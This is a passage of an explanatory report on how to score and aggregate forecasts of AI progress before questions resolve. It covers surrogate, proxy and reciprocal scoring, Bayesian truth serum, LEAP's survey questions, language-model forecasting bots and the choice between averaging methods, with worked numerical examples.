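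Surrogate scoring's advantage shrank when forecasts were scarce. The researchers repeatedly drew small groups of forecasters so that each question had only four or five forecasts on average. Surrogate scores still had correlations above 0.5 in more than half of the datasets, which no other method did. But proxy scoring reached correlations above 0.8, and above 0.9, in more datasets than surrogate scoring did, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. Unlike surrogate scoring, it doesn't need to estimate error rates, which takes a lot of data. When the researchers measured how well people ranked events from less to more likely, all five methods were about equally good at finding the best forecasters, even with the full data.

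Two features of the test make it easier than the task facing an organiser who wants scores early. The first is that the main results use each person's last forecast on a question, made when much of the news was already out. Using first forecasts instead lowered the slope of the line from 0.744 to 0.687, according to the accepted manuscript of Liu and colleagues, and made the correlations slightly lower. This loss is modest, which is encouraging for early scoring. The second feature, which is more serious for AI, is that in the seven tournament datasets most forecasters were on the right side of 50% for 86% to 96% of the questions, so a stand-in for the answer drawn from the group was usually good. In the other seven datasets, the range was 58% to 76%.

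The test also cannot show whether people would report honestly if an organiser paid them by surrogate score, because it used forecasts that already existed.

### When the whole panel makes the same mistake

The most doubtful assumption for a panel forecasting AI progress is that the forecasters' mistakes are independent given the true answer. Panel members read the same papers, watch the same benchmark charts and follow many of the same people. If these sources are misleading, the forecasters will be wrong together, and the organiser will see only that they agree.

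In this example, the shared sources point to "yes" on 15 of 100 questions about AI and to "no" on the other 85. An answer drawn from any panel member is "yes" 80% of the time on the first group and 10% of the time on the second. The organiser finds that a single answer is "yes" on 20.5% of the questions, two answers are both "yes" on 10.45%, and three are all "yes" on 7.765%. These fractions are exactly the same as in the earlier example, so he again estimates e1 = 0.2, e0 = 0.1 and a 15% share of "yes" answers.

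But AI then progresses faster than the sources suggested. All 15 of the expected questions resolve "yes", and so do 20 of the other 85. The panel's answers were wrong 20% of the time on the 15 expected questions and 90% of the time on the other 20, or 60% of the time overall. The true e1 is therefore 0.6, while the organiser assumed 0.2. His estimate of e0 happens to be correct, and he was right that fewer than half of the questions would resolve "yes", so the whole error comes from the shared sources.

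Suppose one forecaster has seen further than the rest and gives 80% to an event that does happen. The stand-in is "yes" only 40% of the time, so her average surrogate score is

0.4 × (−0.263) + 0.6 × 1.451 = 0.77

A forecast of 20% on the same question has a corrected score of 1.623 if the stand-in is "yes" and −0.091 if it is "no". Its average is

0.4 × 1.623 + 0.6 × (−0.091) = 0.59

Lower scores are better, so the worse forecast gets the better score. This can also happen when scores are averaged over all the questions, not just the surprising ones. If she gives 80% to all 35 events that happen and 20% to the other 65, her average surrogate score over the 100 questions is 0.32, while a colleague who says 20% to everything averages 0.26. Her true Brier score is 0.08, and the colleague's is 0.50.

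With the wrong e1, a forecast's expected surrogate score on a question that resolves "yes" is the same as if "yes" had only a 43% chance. Forecasts near 43% therefore score best, and a forecast of 20% scores better than one of 80% because it is closer to 43%. If the assumed e1 is 0.2, this reversal occurs once the true e1 exceeds 0.55.

The method fails here because agreement can show only what the forecasters have in common. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation. When people judge whether essays are well written, for example, there may be no objective answer, and the method works only if the essay's real quality is the only thing linking their judgements. On an AI panel, a shared belief about the pace of progress may link the forecasts, and the organiser would then be measuring how well each forecaster matches that belief. This is a real risk, since AI progress outpaced many of the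 forecasts in the XPT.

The assumption that the questions are independent is also doubtful. The organiser learns the error rates by treating each question as a new observation, but AI questions with a common cause provide far fewer independent observations than there are questions. The questions also differ in difficulty. A panel that discriminates well on next year's benchmark scores may not discriminate at all on AGI, and error rates estimated from a mixture of the two kinds of question would be wrong for both.

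Surrogate scores work especially badly for questions about rare disasters, such as human extinction, where a substitute for the answer is most needed. Suppose a panel gives an average of 3% to the catastrophes that would happen and 2% to those that would not. Then 1 − e0 − e1 is 0.01, so the correction multiplies every difference in score by 100. When the true answer is no, the surrogate score for a forecast of 1% has a standard deviation of about 27, although the Brier score itself only ranges from 0 to 2. No realistic number of questions could average out that much noise.

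### Judging language models against the crowd

Some researchers use a stand-in for the final outcome without any correction. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) test how language models revise their forecasts after reading a piece of news. Their test, EvolveCast, compares each model's revision with the change in Metaculus' community prediction over the same period, never with the final outcome.

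The test contains 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, built from 203 yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts each. To find when news arrived, the researchers looked for new comments on a question, searched for articles from the preceding week, and kept the article most similar to the comment. A model gives one forecast before it sees the headline and another afterwards. The researchers then check whether its forecast moved in the same direction as the community's and by a similar amount.

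Yuan and colleagues argue that outcomes would be a poor standard because they reward lucky guesses. If an event had a 60% chance given the available news and then happened, a model that said 100% would score better than one that said 60%. But over many such questions, a proper scoring rule favours the model that says 60%. The stronger argument for using the crowd's prediction as the standard is that it changes with the news, so researchers can judge each revision separately, whereas each question has only one outcome.

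Because EvolveCast compares a model's revision with the community's, any mistake by the community counts against a model that avoids it. Suppose a piece of news justifies moving from 30% to 54%, but the community moves only to 35%. A model that makes the correct revision differs from the community's change by 19 points, while a model that ignores the news differs by only 5. EvolveCast would give the model that ignored the news a better score on the size of the revision, although it would mark that model wrong on direction.

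Yuan and colleagues cite as evidence that Metaculus' community prediction is reliable that about half of its observed frequencies lie within a 90% interval around perfect calibration. This is weaker support than they suggest, because about nine in ten should lie there if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. They also rescale the human forecasts before comparing them with the models' forecasts. If the formula in the paper uses the standard logistic function, a community prediction of 100% becomes 73%, which makes the sizes of human and model revisions hard to compare.

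The researchers tested six small open models, three of them trained to reason step by step. When the models stated their confidence in words, the direction of their revisions matched the community's in 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing among "up", "down" and "no change" would match in about a third. The format may be part of the problem. The models had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a change of less than about 10 percentage points, but the researchers counted even the smallest movement by the community as a change. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best one agreed with the community in nearly half of cases.

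Yuan and colleagues conclude that language models revise their forecasts inconsistently and usually too little. Errors in the crowd's forecasts alone cannot easily explain why these six models agreed so poorly with the crowd on the direction of revisions. The finding that the revisions were usually too small is less secure, because the forecasts were rescaled and the scale was coarse. Neither finding necessarily holds for the much larger models that laboratories have released since.

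### What an organiser can do

An organiser who has some resolved AI questions can estimate the error rates from them instead of inferring the rates from agreement. e1 is 1 minus the panel's average forecast for the events that happened, and e0 is its average forecast for the events that did not. In the example of the 100 questions, a panel with the same habits on earlier questions would have given an average of 40% to the events that happened and 10% to the rest, so e1 would be 0.6 and e0 would be 0.1. A forecast of 80% on a question that resolves "yes" would again score 0.08 on average.

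But the corrected scores would be much noisier. That forecast would score −2.32 if the stand-in is "yes" and 1.68 if it is "no". The standard deviation rises from 0.69 to 1.96, so the organiser needs about eight times as many questions to get the same precision.

The resolved questions also have to resemble the open ones. An organiser should use only questions whose deadlines have passed, because those that resolve early are mostly successes, and may not be typical successes. If there are enough questions, the organiser should estimate separate error rates for benchmarks, employment and regulation. The organiser should also expect these rates to change. For example, a panel that has underestimated progress for two years may overcorrect in the third, so that its e1 falls and its e0 rises.

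Even with correct error rates, a forecaster can still gain by sharing the panel's mistakes. Suppose the original rates of 0.2 and 0.1 are exactly right. On questions that resolve "yes", one forecaster always says 80%. Another says 80% when the stand-in is right and 20% when it is wrong, because she relies on the same sources as the person it came from. Her true Brier score on these questions averages 0.32, against 0.08 for the first forecaster. Her surrogate score averages −0.23, while the first forecaster's is still 0.08. The second forecaster therefore looks far better despite being worse, and no choice of resolved questions for estimating the error rates would reveal this.

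The remedy is a stand-in whose mistakes have different causes from the panel's. For a benchmark question, this might be a provisional test by an evaluator who has nothing to do with the panel, with error rates taken from earlier provisional tests that the final results confirmed or contradicted. For a question about AI and employment, it might be an early official estimate that statisticians later revise. Another group of forecasters would help only if it relied on different evidence, which is hard to arrange in a field this small. (Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts, does not claim to recover the true score at all.)

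An organiser can test surrogate scores on resolved questions before relying on them for open ones. The organiser would estimate the error rates on half of the resolved questions, calculate surrogate scores on the other half as if the answers were unknown, and compare them with the true Brier scores. The test would reveal forecasters who share the panel's errors, because their surrogate scores would be much better than their true ones. It needs more resolved AI questions than most panels have. For example, only some of the XPT's 38 known outcomes concern AI.

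With so few outcomes, he can at least recalculate the scores under a range of plausible error rates, for example with e1 from 0.2 to 0.6. If a forecaster ranks near the top at one end of the range and near the bottom at the other, her position depends on how wrong the panel is, which he does not know. Even a stable ranking could reflect errors that the forecasters share with the stand-in. The ranking might be good enough for deciding whose written reasons to read first, but it is a weak basis for awarding prizes or weighting forecasts.

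## Scoring people on how well they predict other people's answers

Surrogate scores require error rates that few AI panels can supply. Simpler methods don't correct for error and reward people for giving answers close to other people's. These methods need only the other answers, so an organiser can use them on questions that will not resolve for decades, or ever. Whether they produce good forecasts depends on what the other people are trying to do.

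### Two groups that predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser splits people with good track records into two groups that have no contact. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group and earns more the closer she gets.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use an example with three forecasters to explain why people might answer honestly. The forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can enter 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could settle on any of the three numbers, because if two people enter 100 million, the third gains nothing by entering a better estimate.

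If one of the three always does the serious work and the other two know it, only an answer of 500 million can win the prize. The other two will then do the work as well, provided the prize is worth the effort and they expect careful people to reach the same number.

The argument is weaker for the method that organisers would use, which rewards closeness to a median. If one member of a team of twelve enters 500 million and the other eleven enter 100 million, the median is still 100 million. The argument therefore holds only if a forecaster on the opposite team believes that most of the twelve are working hard. To make this more likely, Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people who value their reputation for rigour, requiring everyone to contribute to a team discussion and giving prizes for the best written reasons.

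### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, members of the public answered ten questions in early June 2021 about what would happen on 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. The researchers told one group that the five people closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. They told another that the five people whose answers were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters would win. In the control group, five people won by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

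The table shows each group's median error (lower is better), on a scale where the control group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.

| Group | Error of the median forecast | Error across all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

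Both scored groups beat the control group, and their median forecasts had almost the same error, which was the main measure. This small gap does not prove that the methods are equally good. When we compare averages instead of medians, scoring against outcomes improved on the control group by 0.18 and reciprocal scoring by 0.12, but the difference between those improvements has a margin of error of about 0.14.

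On the second measure, people scored against outcomes did significantly better than people scored against superforecasters. But that measure adds up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, so it rewards narrow ranges whether or not they are justified, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by entering the same number for all five percentiles. The training for the group scored against outcomes included an example in which the narrower range won, which may explain part of the group's lead.

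The experiment also left out the hardest part of the problem. Its questions had public data and would be answered within weeks, and ordinary participants had little reason to think they knew better than the panel whose answers they were predicting.

For the second experiment, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters in the summer of 2020. They asked the teams how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 hypothetical policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

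The researchers read this agreement as a sign that the method gives stable answers, but both teams were paid for agreeing and could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. The rankings can't be checked against actual outcomes, because nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that the government never adopted. The forecasts of total deaths, which can be checked, were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, against just under 379,000 reported deaths. For 2021, the forecasters gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

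Afterwards, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The most common reason they gave was that their own team's median, even if wrong, seemed a good guide to the other team's median.

### Scoring against an aggregate

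Proxy scoring needs only one group. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the unknown outcome with a stand-in probability, or proxy, and penalises each forecaster by the squared distance between her forecast and the proxy. The proxy can be any estimate of the true probability, including an aggregate of the panel's own forecasts.

The rule is strictly proper if, and only if, the proxy is unbiased. This means that whatever the true probability is, the proxy must equal it on average. It can be wrong every single time. The reason is that

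expected penalty = (report − average proxy)² + variance of the proxy

and the forecaster controls only the first term. Suppose she believes the probability is 70% and thinks the proxy is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. Reporting 70% gives her an expected penalty of 0.01, and reporting 80% gives her 0.02. If she thinks the proxy will be 50% or 70%, its average is 60%, so her best report is 60%.

The actual outcome is an unbiased proxy, since an event with a 70% chance counts as 1 in 70% of cases and as 0 in the rest, which averages 0.7. Ordinary scoring is therefore a special case of proxy scoring. An aggregate of forecasts is not guaranteed to be unbiased. Witkowski and colleagues accept that it will be slightly biased in practice, but think a forecaster would rarely know the direction of the bias well enough to exploit it.

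One study tested how well proxy scores identify the better of two forecasters, using 98 questions from the third year of the Good Judgment Project. The proxy, used in place of the real outcome, was the extremized mean (the average forecast, moved away from 50%). The test used forecasts from the first week of each question and covered 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. With 30 questions, proxy scores picked the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, probably because a single surprising outcome cannot distort them.

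For an organiser who wants to weight forecasts on open questions, a more useful result is that proxy scores on 30 such questions correctly predicted 71% of the time which of two people would be more accurate on them. True scores from 30 other, resolved questions did no better. Like the tests of surrogate scores, this test used existing forecasts, so it cannot show whether people would answer honestly if they were paid by proxy score.

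### Why it pays to hide a dissenting view

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a system will pass some test, and expects the panel's aggregate to be 30%. If the organiser scores her against the outcome by squared error, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.41 for reporting 30%. If he scores her against the aggregate, she expects a penalty of 0.25 for reporting 80% and none for reporting 30%. Scoring against the aggregate therefore rewards her for hiding her disagreement, which is the information the panel most needs from her.

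She can expect the others to give a different answer from hers without thinking them foolish. Suppose a well-known estimate puts the arrival of AGI in 2050, and every member of two large groups also has private evidence that is as reliable as that estimate. Hers points to 2030, so she averages the two and believes 2040. She expects the other group's private evidence to point to 2040 on average, since that is the date she thinks is right. They will average their evidence with the published 2050, so her best prediction of their median is 2045.

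If the others reason the same way, they will also move towards 2050, so she should answer 2047 or 2048, and then an even later year. The only stable result is that everyone answers 2050 and the organiser learns nobody's private evidence. John Maynard Keynes described the same problem in 1936 with a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers find prettiest.

Karger and colleagues present a mathematical model in which forecasters report honestly, but its forecasters have no shared starting point. Each has one independent estimate, which is also her best guess of what the others will say. The model's forecasters also want to be right, and this second motive helps in the AGI example. If everyone cares as much about being right as about matching the others, our forecaster answers 2043, which is much closer to her real belief.

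They also reply that a forecaster has no reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. That is reasonable for elections and oil prices, but AI progress outpaced many of the XPT's forecasts, so a panellist could have good grounds for thinking the group is too cautious about AI.

The proposed solution to the problem of private information is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes they search independently, and anyone who finds the article still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

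### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward an unpopular answer. Each person chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the group will choose each option. An answer scores well if it proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of a panel say that AGI already exists and the panel predicted 20%, that answer earns a bonus of ln(30/20) = 0.41, while "no" earns ln(70/80) = −0.13. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. Answering honestly can give a person the best expected score because she usually takes her own opinion as a sign that others share it, so she expects it to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. The proof requires a large group whose members started from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have since learned. Even then, the method rewards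 people for giving their sincere opinions, which can be wrong even when most of the group shares them.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the organiser needs | People and questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Two separate groups with good records | About a dozen people per group; one question is enough to pay them | People gain by moving towards a widely known number |
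| Proxy scoring | An estimate that is right on average | One group; dozens of questions to rank its members | People gain by copying any bias they can foresee |
| Bayesian truth serum | Two answers from each person | A large group; one question is enough | It assumes a common starting point |

Forecasters can collude under all three methods. Under reciprocal scoring, two friends on opposite teams can agree on a number and skip the research. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous, using more than two of them, or scoring each person against randomly chosen members of other teams. Under proxy scoring, a bloc of forecasters can pull the aggregate towards its own number and then score well for being close to it. Leaving each person's forecast out of the proxy used to score her stops her from doing this alone, but not with friends. Under Bayesian truth serum, a bloc can score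 well by secretly agreeing on an answer that nobody else expects to be common.

### Experts on digital minds

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging which questions and explanations are most useful.

Whether a computer has experiences is one of the hardest questions to resolve. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. The median participant gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 50%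 by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

No agreed test could settle these forecasts even if the systems existed. The survey therefore also asked participants to predict their peers' answers about timing and about how many members of the public would believe in digital minds. Caviola and Saad then compared how well participants predicted their peers' answers with the participants' own forecasts about digital minds.

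Asking for a belief and a prediction separately removes one problem with reciprocal scoring. A participant who thinks the chance of an event by 2030 is 2% can say so, and then predict that her peers' median will be 20%. If that prediction is right, she gets full credit without hiding her view. But the score measures how well she knows opinion in her field, and it would be the same if her own answer were 2%, 20% or 90%. It therefore gives her no incentive to think hard about the event itself.

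The score also depends on who takes part. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups on digital minds and warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider the subject important. A participant who knew this could predict her peers better without knowing anything more about machine consciousness. The selection may not have changed the median date much, since they report that a larger survey of AI researchers and a survey of the American public also put the 50% point at 2050.

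### When a share of votes is not a probability

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

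Experts predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of votes. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario, but a share of votes can differ greatly from a probability.

Suppose one forecaster is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that exactly 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 30% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both answer 30%, because that is the average share each expects, but the first sees no chance that a majority will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 30% chance.

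If the second forecaster gives his median for the share, he should answer 0% rather than 30%, because he thinks a share of 0% is more likely than not. If he put the chance of the breakthrough at 51%, his median would be 100%. When a question asks for one number without specifying an average or a median, he has to guess which to give.

Readers raised this objection in November 2025. They also objected that "slow" was the lowest option, so a panellist would have to choose it even if AI made much less progress than it described. A vote for "slow" therefore does not mean that the slow scenario came true. That scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours.

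One of the report's authors accepted the second point but defended using probabilities, arguing that the panel's later judgement would resolve the question. This argument has some merit, because the average share of panellists a forecaster expects to choose a scenario is the probability that a random panellist will choose it. If the panel will be nearly unanimous whatever happens, this is close to the probability that the scenario will be the best match. But the survey did not ask how much panellists would agree, and they disagree widely about AI now.

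By early December the institute had changed its report and announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording matches what the experts were asked, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

### Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists

A later LEAP question also relies on the panel's opinion but asks for a real probability. In the survey of April and May 2026, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP asked how likely it was that more than half of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance. LEAP also asked when this would happen if it did.

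The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Nobody is likely to test a system in every occupation, so the question might never resolve if read strictly. Resolving it by vote avoids this problem and draws on many people's judgement, whereas the XPT's question about AGI depends on Nick Bostrom's judgement alone.

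The drawback is that panellists are forecasting an opinion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that AGI as defined will exist before 2100. She thinks there is an 85% chance that a majority would recognise it in time if it does exist, and a 5% chance that a majority would declare it by mistake if it does not. Her answer should be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 77%. Someone who reads this as her probability of AGI will underestimate it by 13 points. Forecasts of dates have the same problem. If AGI arrives in 2040 and the panel takes five years to agree, the right answer to the question is 2045.

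Voters may not apply the definition closely either. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panellist who remembered that version could vote "no" on a system that met the official definition.

A result near 50% would also depend on who was on the panel. LEAP's first surveys had 339 experts, and a majority of a panel that size is 170. If 165 members agreed that AGI existed, replacing five sceptics with five believers would change the resolution without any change in AI. Panellists who had forecast an early date would also have a reason to vote "yes" early. The institute has announced monthly surveys only through 2028, while the question runs to the end of the century. Whoever writes such a question should specify who will vote, how often, and who will replace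 them, and should preferably choose voters with no forecasts of their own at stake.

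## Combining many forecasts into one

Readers usually want one number from a panel, even when its members disagree widely. The simplest way to combine their forecasts is to take the mean. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) cites the classic case from 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton found that the mean of 800 guesses at the weight of an ox was within a pound of its true weight of 1,198 pounds. The guesses that were too high and those that were too low mostly cancelled out.

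Averaging probabilities has a similar benefit. Suppose five panel members give 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that some system will score 50% on benchmark X by the deadline. The mean is 27%. If a system succeeds, the members' Brier scores average 1.15, while the mean forecast scores 1.07. If none does, the members average 0.23 and the mean forecast scores 0.15. The mean forecast is 0.08 better in both cases. This difference always equals twice the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean), so averaging helps more when members disagree more. The mean forecast may still score worse than the best member, and it keeps any error that all five share.

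To improve on the plain mean, an organiser can choose whose forecasts to include, how old a forecast can be, how much weight each one gets, which kind of average to take, and whether to move the result away from 50%.

### Whose forecasts to include

A larger panel is more accurate only if its members make different mistakes. If each member's errors have a standard deviation of σ, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the mean of n forecasts has a standard deviation of

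σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ at 20 percentage points and ρ at 0.5, the error is 20 points for one member, 14.8 for ten and 14.2 for 274, and it never falls below 14.1. After the first ten or so, adding members of equal skill barely reduces the error, and adding weaker ones can easily increase it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an organiser can pick out a better small group of forecasters before any question resolves. They used 14 datasets from the same sources as the tests of surrogate scores, and ranked forecasters by five scores that need only other people's forecasts, including surrogate and proxy scores. For each question, they then averaged the forecasts of the top-ranked people who had answered it, taking ten people or 10% of the whole crowd, whichever was more.

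Across the 14 datasets, the mean of everybody's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.290. The mean of the selected forecasts scored between 0.221 and 0.230, depending on which of the five scores the researchers used to select them. Selection by surrogate score beat the plain mean in 12 datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In the largest dataset, with 3,086 forecasters, the Brier score fell from 0.151 to 0.063. It fell less in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, from 0.180 to 0.158. Wang and colleagues suggest that forecasters there had answered too few questions (28 to 37 on average) for the scores to measure their skill well.

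Peer-based scores favour people who share the panel's errors, so using them to select forecasters of AI progress might exclude the few who correctly expected it to be fast. Wang and colleagues advise caution when forecasters discuss the questions before answering and when they are machines trained on similar data with similar methods.

### AI systems as panel members

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournament, ten professional forecasters compete with bots, which are programs that use a language model, usually with a search tool, to answer forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them.

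On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one team's probability for the correct answer to the other's. If the professionals gave the correct answer 70%, a gap of 0.26 means the bots gave it 69.8%, and a gap of 12.08 means they gave it 62%. The smaller gap could easily be luck (p = 0.935), but this does not prove that the ten bots were as good as the professionals. In the spring round the bots trailed by 1.25 points, with a confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead.

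*FutureEval Spring Results* explains that Metaculus chose the ten bots by ranking them on questions the professionals had not answered, then compared the team with the professionals on 99 others. Using the same questions for both steps would have favored some bots that were merely lucky on them and made the team look too good. In that round, the best two bots together did better than the best one alone, teams of up to ten performed about equally well, and larger teams did worse. Metaculus takes the median of a team's answers to yes-or-no questions, so a large number of weak bots can outvote a few strong ones.

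Many of the bots also resemble one another. Metaculus ran 65 of the spring bots itself, all with the same prompt, and eleven of them used the same model with different search tools. The prompt included an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is reasonable advice for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", but on questions about AI benchmarks it could push all 65 forecasts in the same wrong direction. An organiser should therefore combine the forecasts of bots that share a model or a prompt into one before adding them to a panel.

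FutureEval asks general questions, so its results do not show how well bots forecast AI progress. The spring questions covered 17 categories, including elections, sport and the climate. AI was one of them, with typical questions about Tesla's deliveries or whether OpenAI would file to list its shares. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Its author asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute whether telling a bot to adopt a fast-progress view would help. They said the bot merely gives higher numbers on every AI question, without working out what the view implies. Adding bots to a panel could therefore reinforce its human members' tendency to underestimate the speed of AI progress.

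### How recent the forecasts should be

If members can revise whenever they like, some of their latest forecasts may predate important news. Suppose four members said 20% two months ago, and a fifth says 80% today, after a laboratory has released a strong model. The mean is 32%. If the weight of a forecast halves every 30 days, the four old forecasts each get a quarter of the new one's weight, and the aggregate rises to 50%. If the organiser drops all forecasts more than a month old, the aggregate is 80%, but it depends on one person's forecast.

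How quickly old forecasts should lose weight depends on how quickly news arrives. They stay useful when there is little news, but a major release can make last week's forecasts obsolete. For benchmark questions, it would make sense to ask everyone again after each major release, or to discount forecasts made before it. A member who confirms her old number after the release has had a chance to consider the news, so the organiser should treat it as a new forecast.

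If an event could happen at any time before a deadline, its probability should fall as time passes without it happening, even without other news. Members' old forecasts of such an event therefore tend to be too high.

Metaculus' community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. A survey such as LEAP needs this weighting less, because its members all answer within the same round.

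### How much weight each person should get

The main evidence for decay and weighting comes from *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment in the Good Judgment Project. Over two seasons, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls and compared their forecasts of 261 events. Market participants traded contracts whose prices served as the group's forecasts, and were ranked by earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and were ranked by Brier score.

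Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls, but the team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with better past scores and adjusted the result for systematic over- or underconfidence (recalibration). The polls' advantage was greatest at the beginning of long questions. This is encouraging for AI panels, although their questions often stay open much longer than the tournament's.

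The comparison with the simple mean was slightly uneven because markets weight people automatically. Atanasov and colleagues explain that traders who bet correctly grow richer and so gain more influence over the price. The polls' later win also depended on decay, recalibration and teamwork, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. It did not depend on superforecasters, because the researchers left them out of the analysis, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

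An organiser with access to both a prediction market and a poll can combine their forecasts. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone.

Weighting by past accuracy does not always help. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Chen and colleagues that found no benefit from it. One possible reason is that the organiser misjudges which forecasters are better. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with standard deviations of 10 and 20 points. The ideal weights are 80% for the better forecaster and 20% for the other, which give the combined forecast an error of 8.9 points. Equal weights give 11.2. If the organiser mistakenly gives 80% to the worse forecaster, the error is 16.1. When only a few questions have resolved,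 weights close to equal are safer.

### Using updates as weights

A new panel has no past scores, but it may have a record of how its members revise their forecasts. Pavel Atanasov says in Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* that the Good Judgment Project used "behavioral patterns" alongside track records in its weights. An organiser could similarly base weights on how much and how often each member updates, compared with others on the same questions.

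For example, the organiser might give double weight to members who update often and in small steps. If these are the two who said 40% and 60% about benchmark X, the weighted mean is 34% instead of 27%. Much larger weights would be hard to justify, because neither the frequency nor the size of updates reliably predicts any one person's accuracy. Small updates are mainly a sign of good first forecasts, and frequent updates are mainly a sign of later improvement, so he could weight size more heavily when a question opens and frequency more heavily as it gets older.

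This scheme assumes that the link between updating and accuracy also holds for AI, and that members have revised enough forecasts for a fair comparison. It can also backfire. A member who gives every surprising advance a very low probability also makes small updates, and doubling her weight makes the aggregate worse if AI progress is fast.

The organiser should calculate the aggregate with and without the weights, and tell readers when the difference is large.

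### Which average to take

The mean and the median are the most common averages. The median ignores how far the highest and lowest forecasts are from the middle. The main alternative is the average of log-odds, where the organiser converts each probability to odds, takes the natural logarithm, averages the results and converts the average back to a probability.

The log-odds of the five forecasts about benchmark X are −2.94, −2.20, −1.39, −0.41 and 0.41. Their average is −1.31, which corresponds to odds of 0.27, or a probability of 21%. The last row of the table shows the extremized forecast, obtained by multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5.

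| Method | Aggregate | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 1.07 | 0.15 |
| Median | 20% | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| Average of log-odds | 21% | 1.24 | 0.09 |
| Average of log-odds × 1.5 | 12% | 1.54 | 0.03 |

A single question cannot show which method is best, because the highest aggregate will always score best if the event happens and the lowest will if it does not. Over many similar questions, the extremized 12% would score better than the mean of 27% if such events happened less than about 20% of the time.

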